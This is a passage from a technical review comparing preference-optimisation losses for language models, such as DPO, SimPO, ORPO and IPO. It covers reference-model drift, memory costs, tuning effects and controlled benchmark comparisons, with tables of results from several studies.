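They measured the divergence on preferred responses from a held-out set, which could miss drift in the policy's own responses. In Ahrabian and colleagues' results for Phi-3, DPO and SimPO had almost the same divergence per token, which is somewhat reassuring.

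Meng and colleagues give three reasons for the low drift: a small learning rate, preference data that covers many subjects and tasks, and large models' tendency to learn from new data without forgetting what they knew. They trained for one epoch on the preference data, with learning rates between $3\times10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, at least 20 times lower than in their SFT stage. They didn't vary these factors separately, so the explanation is plausible but untested. DPO training in the same experiments also used one epoch and a similar range of learning rates, so its low drift may come as much from these settings as from the reference model.

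Accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, supports the view that DPO's reference model offers limited protection. The table shows the scores from the same experiments.

| | Before training | DPO | SimPO | CPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 33.1 | 42.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.7 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 46.9 | 50.0 |
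| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 67.4 | 64.6 |

DPO lost almost 19 points on Llama-3-Instruct, slightly more than SimPO. CPO and ORPO lost far less, and Meng and colleagues suspect that ORPO's supervised term explains its good results. On Mistral-Instruct, however, DPO did best.

Adding a likelihood term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, using pairs labelled by a stronger reward model, raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%. A likelihood term can do part of what a reference model is meant to do, but it pulls the policy towards particular responses, which a penalty on drift from the starting model would not do.

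Hu and colleagues object that, without a reference model, training SimPO until convergence is "never feasible". The loss can always fall further if the rejected response becomes less likely, so training has to be stopped in time. Meng and colleagues saw no collapse with well-tuned settings, but they accept that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its writing degenerates.

DPO has the same problem when each pair has a single label. The objection is stronger against SimPO when raters disagree, because DPO then settles at a gap measured from the reference model, while SimPO's stopping point doesn't depend on where the policy began. Hu and colleagues found that EXPO did better than SimPO on Anthropic-HH, but they trained both for one epoch, so the experiment doesn't test what happens at convergence.

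When developers rely on early stopping to limit drift, a learning rate that keeps drift low on one dataset may allow too much on a dataset twice as large, because the policy takes twice as many steps. Developers who use these losses therefore have reason to measure drift on the policy's own samples. This requires a saved copy of the starting model, but the copy does not need to stay in memory throughout training.

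### Memory and time

Xu and colleagues state that DPO needs twice the memory and twice the processing time of a loss without a reference model. Hong and colleagues claim more narrowly that ORPO halves the number of forward passes, in which a model computes the probabilities of given text. DPO needs four passes per pair of responses because it runs both through two models, while ORPO uses one model and needs two.

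The measured savings are much smaller. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10% compared with a standard DPO implementation, using Llama-3-Base on eight H100 GPUs.

A rough calculation explains these figures. Training the policy requires a forward pass and a backward pass, which computes gradients and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. The frozen reference needs only a forward pass, so it accounts for about a quarter of the total computation, which is saved by dropping it. For memory, a common setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the model being trained, including gradients and the optimiser's running averages, and about 2 for a frozen model. Dropping the reference therefore saves 2 bytes out of 18, or 11%, before counting memory for intermediate results.

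The saving can be even smaller when developers train only a few added parameters. In the translation experiment, DPO's policy and reference differed in 12 million of 13 billion parameters, so a spare copy of those 12 million would have been enough to recreate the reference.

DPO can also avoid holding the reference model in memory during training. The reference model and the dataset are both fixed, so developers can compute each response's log-probability once, store it and unload the model before training starts. For 100,000 pairs, this means storing 200,000 numbers, which takes less than a megabyte. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers ran the reference model separately, but say this wasn't standard practice in 2024.

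| | Models in memory during training | Forward passes per pair | Separate SFT stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, standard | 2 | 4 in each epoch | Yes |
| DPO, stored reference values | 1 | 2 in each epoch, plus 2 once | Yes |
| SimPO and CPO | 1 | 2 in each epoch | Yes |
| ORPO | 1 | 2 in each epoch | No |

Storing the reference model's values saves no computation in a single run of one epoch, but it saves time over several epochs or when developers try many settings on the same data. It doesn't help when training samples fresh responses or updates the reference model, because the stored values no longer apply. With a fixed dataset, saving memory is a weak reason on its own to drop the reference model.

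### When the reference is a poor guide

A better reason to drop the reference model is that it may itself be bad. Suppose two answers are equally long, and the reference model is $e^{20}$ times as likely to write a harmful answer as a safe one. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5 at the start. By the time the model being trained is equally likely to write either answer, its log-ratio between them has moved 20 away from the reference's, and the weight has dropped to 0.119. The same loss without a reference gives the most weight to the pairs that the starting model gets most wrong, so this pair starts with a weight of 0.881 and still has a weight of 0.5 when the answers are tied.

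Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference may not help. In the Mistral-Base setting, a smaller $\beta$ gave better win rates on AlpacaEval 2 despite more drift. With Llama-3-Instruct, a stronger starting model, a $\beta$ as large as 10 worked better. This fits their hypothesis, but they didn't vary reference quality on its own, and the two settings also differ in their preference data.

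A reference can also be mismatched, meaning that training starts from a different model. Suppose the policy in the two-answer example starts with log-probabilities of −60 and −12, but the reference assigns −50 and −20. The log-ratios are −10 and +8, so the gap is −18 before the policy has learned anything. At $\beta=0.1$ the starting weight is 0.858, and the loss pushes the policy to offset a difference between the two models that is unrelated to the raters' preferences. If the original model is unavailable, a loss without a reference avoids this error.

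When the starting model is available but unsuited to the data, developers can improve the reference instead of dropping it. Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on the preferred responses, then used the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference. This adds a training stage that ORPO is designed to avoid, and it helps only if the preferred responses are worth imitating.

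Keeping a reference model is most justified when the starting model is already good and the preference data is narrow. A dataset about one subject can't provide the broad coverage that Meng and colleagues credit with limiting SimPO's drift. DPO's reference may not prevent damage then either, but it allows an explicit KL penalty on the policy's own samples, as in HyPO.

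## What controlled comparisons of the objectives found

Papers that introduce a preference objective usually report that it beats DPO. SimPO's 2024 results are a good example, because later studies repeated much of the set-up with different tuning. Meng and colleagues trained Base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. SFT for the Base models used UltraChat, a set of dialogues. Each Instruct model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the reward model PairRM picked the best and worst to form a preference pair.

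GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on both benchmarks. It compared each one with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions) and with an answer from an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with Arena-Hard win rates in brackets.

| | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 8.4 (1.3) | 17.1 (12.6) | 6.2 (3.3) | 26.0 (22.3) |
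| DPO | 15.1 (10.4) | 26.8 (16.3) | 18.2 (15.9) | 40.3 (32.6) |
| IPO | 11.8 (7.5) | 20.3 (16.2) | 14.4 (17.8) | 35.6 (30.5) |
| KTO | 13.1 (5.6) | 24.5 (17.9) | 14.2 (12.5) | 33.1 (26.4) |
| ORPO | 14.7 (7.0) | 24.5 (20.8) | 12.2 (10.8) | 28.5 (25.8) |
| SimPO | 21.5 (16.6) | 32.1 (21.0) | 22.0 (23.4) | 44.7 (33.8) |

SimPO scores highest in every column, beating DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. DPO beats IPO, KTO and ORPO on that benchmark in all four settings, and Meng and colleagues say that many DPO variants show no advantage over the original.

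The methods rank differently on different benchmarks, even within these experiments. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the Mistral-Base models averaged 63.4 with KTO, 62.8 with ORPO, 59.3 with SimPO and 59.2 with DPO, from a starting score of 57.3. On MT-Bench, the scores were too close to rank the methods.

The tuning was also uneven. Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for every method and combined these with 12 settings of SimPO's $\beta$ and $\gamma$, four settings each for IPO and ORPO, and only three each for DPO and KTO. A full search would give SimPO 48 attempts and DPO 12. The method with more attempts is more likely to get a high score by luck, and a narrow search may miss a rival's best settings.

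### Putting ORPO through the same pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried to remove such differences. They used the same two stages for every loss, SFT followed by training on fixed preference pairs, and searched over both $\beta$ and the learning rate. They had to modify ORPO, because it normally combines the stages and has no $\beta$. They had to modify Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT) as well, which puts ORPO's odds into a pointwise loss.

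The two losses are closely related. Let $P_w$ and $P_l$ be the length-normalised probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. Applying the sigmoid to the log-odds of a probability gives back the probability, so the part of ASFT that uses the preference label simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT-pref}}=-\log P_w-\log(1-P_l)$$

This is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for a classifier with two labels. The corresponding part of ORPO is

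$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO-pref}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT-pref}}+\log\big[P_w(1-P_l)+P_l(1-P_w)\big]$$

The bracket never exceeds 1, so its logarithm is never positive, and ASFT's loss is therefore an upper bound on ORPO's. In the two-answer example, where both probabilities are 0.247, the ASFT term is 1.683 and the ORPO term is 0.693.

Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that $-\log P_w$ already appears in both expressions, so the separate SFT term in the original losses may be redundant. The algebra supports this better for ASFT than for ORPO. If both probabilities fell to 0.1, the ASFT term would rise to 2.408, but the ORPO term would stay at 0.693 because it depends only on the difference in log-odds.

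They tested the idea on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback for both stages. The table again shows AlpacaEval 2 with Arena-Hard in brackets.

| | From the base model, SFT term kept | After SFT, SFT term kept | After SFT, SFT term removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 14.8 (8.4) | 13.4 (7.7) | 24.1 (15.3) |
| ASFT | 14.5 (7.5) | 11.4 (7.5) | 16.4 (10.6) |
| DPO | – | – | 23.4 (17.5) |

Removing the SFT term after a separate SFT stage brought ORPO roughly level with DPO. This probably explains some of ORPO's poor results in 2024, because Meng and colleagues started ORPO from an SFT model but kept the SFT term, as in the middle column. The same term seems to have preserved ORPO's mathematics scores in their experiments, so dropping it may weaken abilities that chat benchmarks don't measure.

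Adding $\beta$, which multiplies the log-odds, helped further. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model, tuning it added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries with a 3B model, it added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. Tuned ASFT won 87% of comparisons on the Reddit task, but without tuning it would have looked like a failed method there.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses after tuning

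The main comparison covered four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) and four pointwise losses (APO-zero, NCA, ASFT and Cal-DPO). Cal-DPO adds two squared terms to a DPO-style loss to give each response's log-ratio its own target.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss and usually three or four learning rates. For SimPO on Llama 8B, they used only one learning rate, taken from the earlier work. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total. They trained the chat models on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, and the Qwen 2.5 models on step-by-step mathematics. In the next table, the summary column gives win rates judged by GPT-4o, the AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-corrected, and the mathematics columns give average accuracy on six tests.

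| | Summaries, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
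| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

On Llama 8B, the four pairwise losses scored within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2, where each score has a standard error of about 0.8. They averaged 5.1 points more than the pointwise losses. Every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise loss on Mistral 7B. The two groups barely differed on summaries, on chat with the 3B model, or on mathematics with Qwen 7B.

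A permutation test checks how unusual this grouping is. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and on the 8B model the pairwise–pointwise split produced the largest difference on every chat measure. This gives a p-value of 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest possible in this test. The test shows that scores are associated with the type of loss, but the two groups also differ in other ways, such as whether the loss has a finite target.

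Comparisons between losses that use the same score are better evidence. ORPO, a pairwise loss, did 7.4 points better on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 8B than ASFT, a pointwise loss with the same score. The researchers also tested the AlphaPO score in both kinds of loss. On mathematics, the pairwise version did better by 0.2 points with Qwen 7B and by 2.4 with Qwen 14B. With the forward KL score from f-DPO, the pairwise version led by 0.3 and 0.9 points.

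Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters most and that the choice of score is secondary. Their forward KL results don't fit the second conclusion. Even the pairwise loss using forward KL reached only 26.7 on Qwen 7B and 28.4 on Qwen 14B, below every pointwise loss in the table. A better reading is that the widely used scores perform similarly, but a poor one can reduce performance more than the choice between pairwise and pointwise does.

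The comparison also leaves out KTO and BCO, which shift their scores by a reference point. In earlier tests by Jung and colleagues, that shift brought a pointwise classifier up to DPO's level, so some other pointwise losses may not share the weakness of the four tested here.

In plots of win rate against KL divergence from the starting model, pairwise losses reached higher win rates on Llama 8B, though the confidence intervals overlapped, and neither group was clearly better on the 3B model. Models trained with odds-based losses still drifted somewhat from the starting model at the largest values of $\beta$, because those losses contain no term for it.

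### The prompt-bias explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that a pairwise loss does better on the same pairs because pointwise losses waste training effort on changing the average score for each prompt, which they call prompt bias. A pairwise loss does not push that average up or down.

For ASFT with $\beta=1$, raising both log-odds by the same small amount changes the loss at a rate of $P_w+P_l-1$. In the two-answer example this rate is −0.507, so raising both reduces the loss. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the rate would be +0.7 and lowering both would reduce the loss, even though the preferred answer is already ahead. On this account, a model with limited capacity uses some of it on these shifts instead of on pairs it still ranks wrongly.

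A toy experiment tested the idea with a small neural network that scored pairs of numbers. In one version of the data, the researchers added 0.9 to both scores for half of the prompts. All losses reached the same accuracy when the data lacked this bias. With the bias, pairwise losses did better in a network with three hidden units. The methods showed no clear difference with one unit and were equally accurate with more than four.

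This shows that the mechanism can produce a gap that appears only at intermediate difficulty. Applying it to language models is more speculative. Gorbatovski and colleagues treat summarisation with a 3B model as easy, chat with the same model as hard and chat with an 8B model as intermediate, but they have no independent measure of difficulty. They also measured how much of the variation in the trained models' scores came from the prompt. The prompt's share was higher for pairwise losses on Llama 8B, as the theory predicts, but the results for the 3B model were mixed.

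In the refusal experiment, DPO made models comply with more unsafe requests, which suggests that controlling absolute scores may also have a benefit. None of the benchmarks in this comparison tests for that.

### Different formulas, similar training

Losses with different formulas can produce almost the same training run. In the toy experiment, where the network outputs a score rather than a probability, DPO, SimPO and ORPO are identical. In a language model their scores differ, but tuning can remove other differences, including those in the shape of the function applied to the score gap.

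Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the best coefficients on Llama 8B were 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO, far below the customary 0.1. The next table shows the effect on each loss, given as its push on a pair divided by its push at a gap of zero.

| Gap | DPO, 0.1 | IPO, 0.1 | DPO, 0.003 | IPO, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 (the example) | 0.71 | −0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
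| 60 | 0.005 | −11 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 200 | 0.000 | −39 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

At 0.1, DPO has almost stopped pushing the responses apart by a gap of 60, while IPO pulls them strongly back together. At the tuned values, both losses still push at that gap almost as hard as they did at the start. IPO's target is then a gap of 500, so the finite target that distinguishes it from DPO may hardly affect a short training run. This helps explain why the two methods score alike after tuning. The losses that Tang and colleagues tuned separately also scored alike.

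The small coefficients also mean these losses do little to limit drift. Developers who choose IPO for its finite target would lose most of the benefit of that target if they tuned only for win rate.

### Twenty DPO variants on school mathematics

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran a broader but less thoroughly tuned comparison, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 Instruct models of 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Nearly all the training data came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The SFT runs used the correct solutions, and the preference runs used pairs from the models' own attempts.

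The largest experiment trained the 1.5B model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds for each. Li compared every alternative with DPO and divided the usual significance threshold by 19 to allow for the number of tests. These are some of the GSM8K scores:

| | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 |
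| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 |
| CPO | 51.4 | 1.6 | +1.7 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li compares this result with a 2018 study of generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, in which most variants failed to beat the original under controlled conditions.

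The result is weaker than "none of 20 variants helps" suggests. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant in the corrected test. If both methods vary as much as DPO did, only a true difference of about 8 points or more would have an 80% chance of being detected. The data are compatible with ORPO and DPOP being a few points better than DPO at these settings. Both have terms that help keep the preferred response's likelihood high, which may be useful when that response is a correct solution.

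Li also discovered that the software had ignored the random seed when shuffling the data, so supposedly separate runs were identical. In reruns at 1.5B, the five main offline methods ranked in the same order, but DPO fell from 51.2 to 49.1 and SimPO from 43.4 to 38.7. According to the appendix, 12 of the 20 variants had identical final training losses on all five seeds, but every variant's accuracy varied. Li does not explain this discrepancy, which makes the significance tests harder to trust.

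The list also describes ODPO as online DPO and AlphaPO as a method based on alpha-divergence, but Amini and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues, respectively, published different methods under those names.

### SimPO's settings in the 20-variant study

Li writes that each variant used its published default settings. For SimPO, the appendix lists $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, while Meng and colleagues used $\beta$ of 2 or 2.5. With Li's settings, $\gamma/\beta$ is 5, so the loss reaches its midpoint only when the preferred response's tokens are, on average, about 148 times as likely as the rejected one's.

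The gradient weight then barely falls as the preferred response's lead grows. It is 0.622 when the two responses tie and still 0.574 when the preferred response leads by 2 per token. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, it would be only 0.047 at that lead. A small $\beta$ also makes the gradient smaller, but the AdamW optimiser largely cancels this by rescaling gradients.

In the tuned mathematics runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best $\beta$ they found for Qwen 2.5 7B was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO. On that model and dataset, Li's shared value of 0.1 was therefore the best for DPO but 200 times smaller than the best value for SimPO. With each method at its best settings, DPO scored 83.0 on GSM8K and SimPO scored 78.9. With Qwen 14B, the scores were 87.3 and 85.9. SimPO still seems worse on this task, but by much less than 11.5 points.

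### Whether rankings reverse with model size

Li's other main finding is that SimPO ranks last on the small models but first on the 7B model. The main scores count an answer only if it is in an exact format, which Li calls strict matching. A more flexible method extracts a number even when the format is wrong. The table gives GSM8K accuracy under both methods where available.

| | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
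|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.2 | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 54.4 | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 52.2 | – | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | – | – | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

SimPO's first place depends on strict matching. With flexible extraction at 7B, DPO is first and SimPO is fourth of the five methods. Strict scores do not usually exceed flexible ones, but they can if a model gives its answer in the right format and then keeps writing, so that the flexible method extracts a later number. Li interprets SimPO's strict score as a sign of unusually good formatting and acknowledges that format contributes to the reversal.

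At 3B, strict matching misses most of what the models can do. The untrained model scores 62.9% with flexible extraction but only 10.7% with strict matching. SFT and DPO raised the strict score but lowered the flexible one by about 20 points, so they appear to have improved the format and damaged the reasoning. These scores are a poor basis for ranking losses by how well they improve mathematical ability.

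The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, while the main runs on smaller models updated every parameter. Li tested LoRA on the 3B model to separate its effect from that of model size, and found almost no difference. Li didn't run full training on a 7B model, so LoRA could still behave differently at that size. Some of the 3B scores also match exactly, which is surprising for separately trained models. SimPO scored 6.90% with and without LoRA, and the original SFT run and its LoRA counterpart both scored 18.04%.

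Li didn't rerun the 7B experiments after fixing the seeds, so each method has in effect one run. SimPO's two-point lead over DPO on the strict score therefore comes from single runs on 1,319 problems, where each score has a sampling error of about one point. It is safer to conclude that a ranking on a small model can't be assumed to hold on a larger one. Li notes that a benchmark by Spangher and colleagues (2025), with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, used only one model size and so could not test whether rankings hold across sizes.

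After training on GSM8K, the methods differed little on other tasks. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and an online reinforcement learning method spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 points on MATH, a set of competition problems. A difference that small is within the sampling error for 5,000 problems, so it doesn't support Li's claim that the ranking inverts on MATH. Averages on three general reasoning tests spanned 0.47 points.

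### Performance away from the best settings

Many developers can do only a few runs, so a comparison of best scores isn't much use to them. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore examined the whole range of results for DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO on Phi-3 Medium. The study took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

With both methods at their best settings, SimPO beat DPO on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. Between the models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell to 44.3%. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the SFT model, while the other two methods had higher average scores across the search.

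The advantage depends partly on which settings the researchers tried. DPO's $\beta$ ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ranged from 1 to 2.5, around values that earlier work had found to be good. A search with more extreme values will contain more bad runs. The learning rates ranged from $10^{-6}$, the highest that Meng and colleagues had used for preference training, to $2\times10^{-5}$.

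Gorbatovski and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Llama models with lower learning rates. When they varied the ratio of learning rate to $\beta$, losses with a reference model were generally more stable than odds-based losses. For someone with a small budget, the safest inference is that SimPO is a reasonable choice near its published settings, but neither study shows that it is less sensitive to bad settings in general.

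### Explaining the disagreements

Tuning explains much of the disagreement among chat benchmark results. The clearest case is IPO on Mistral 7B with UltraChat and UltraFeedback. In the 2024 comparison, IPO had a length-corrected win rate of 11.8%, against 21.5% for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues more than doubled IPO's rate, to 24.5%, while their SimPO result was less than two points higher, at 23.1%.

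Differences in generation settings and software may have contributed to the different results, but the earlier search also didn't include coefficients below 0.01 for DPO or IPO. The later study's best results on this model came at 0.005 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO. Some implementations of IPO average log-ratios over tokens, which makes its coefficients harder to compare, but DPO's $\beta$ has the same meaning in both studies.

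But SimPO sometimes keeps its lead under equal tuning. In the large search by Matrenok and colleagues, SimPO was well ahead of DPO for Llama on UltraFeedback, level with it for Mistral and behind it on programming problems. SimPO also had the lowest mathematics scores of the four main pairwise losses in Gorbatovski and colleagues' table. These results suggest that SimPO does relatively well when a model judges chat answers and relatively badly when a program checks whether an answer is right.

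The judge may contribute to this pattern. GPT-4 models judged most of the chat comparisons, and Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. Meng and colleagues suspect that the lack of a length correction helped CPO, whose long answers scored 22.6 on Arena-Hard for Mistral-Instruct, compared with 21.0 for SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues had another model, Kimi K2.5, rate their Llama 8B models on MT-Bench. All four pairwise losses again scored above all four pointwise ones, so that result doesn't depend on a single judge.

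There is less evidence from human judgments. Training Gemma-2-9B with SimPO moved it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. Voters preferred the trained model, but the ranking had no matching DPO model, so the result is little evidence about the effect of the loss.

The effect of the pairs' source on the ranking is less clear. In the 2024 results, SimPO's lead over DPO was 6.4 and 3.8 points with UltraFeedback's stored responses, and 5.3 and 4.4 points with pairs from the models' own answers. The starting models also changed between the two settings, so these numbers are not enough to establish or rule out an effect. All the comparisons of preference losses here used a fixed dataset throughout training, and Gorbatovski and colleagues explicitly limit their conclusions to that case.

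### The loss compared with data and model size

The next table compares several changes by length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The rows on ORPO, pairwise losses, model size, and DPO versus SimPO after tuning come from Gorbatovski and colleagues. The other rows come from Meng and colleagues.

| Change | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO to SimPO, Llama 3.1 8B, both tuned | 26.8 | 27.7 | 0.8 |
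| DPO to SimPO, Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 |
| Average pointwise to average pairwise loss, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 27.7 | 5.1 |
| Better reward model to label the pairs, SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 | 53.7 | 9.0 |
| ORPO in one stage to ORPO after separate SFT | 14.8 | 24.1 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B to Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 11.4 | 26.8 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3-Base to Llama-3-Instruct, with new pairs, DPO | 18.2 | 40.3 | 22.1 |

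For the same starting model, relabelling the pairs with a stronger reward model improved results twice as much as switching from DPO to SimPO. The earlier experiment by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also suggests that the data matters, since DPO improved or harmed the same model depending on the dataset.

However, more data isn't always useful. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data before preference training and found that about 10% of UltraChat (roughly 20,000 dialogues) was enough to reach at least 95% of the final AlpacaEval 2 score.

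Li ranks four factors by their effect on GSM8K scores: model size (about 50 points), training approach (about 10), online instead of offline training (about 9), and the loss (about 1). The order is plausible, but the point estimates aren't reliable. The figure for model size reflects answer format as well as ability, and the 0.5B model's prompt had no worked examples, while the 1.5B and 7B models' prompts had eight.

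The figure for the loss seems too low even by Li's own results. DPO, IPO and KTO differed by 3.2 points in the corrected 1.5B runs, and the four preference losses at 7B differed by 5.6 points under strict matching. A bad loss or bad settings can lower scores by far more than that. Among three online reinforcement learning losses on the 1.5B model, one reached 58.0%, another reached 39.6%, and the third collapsed to 5.2%.
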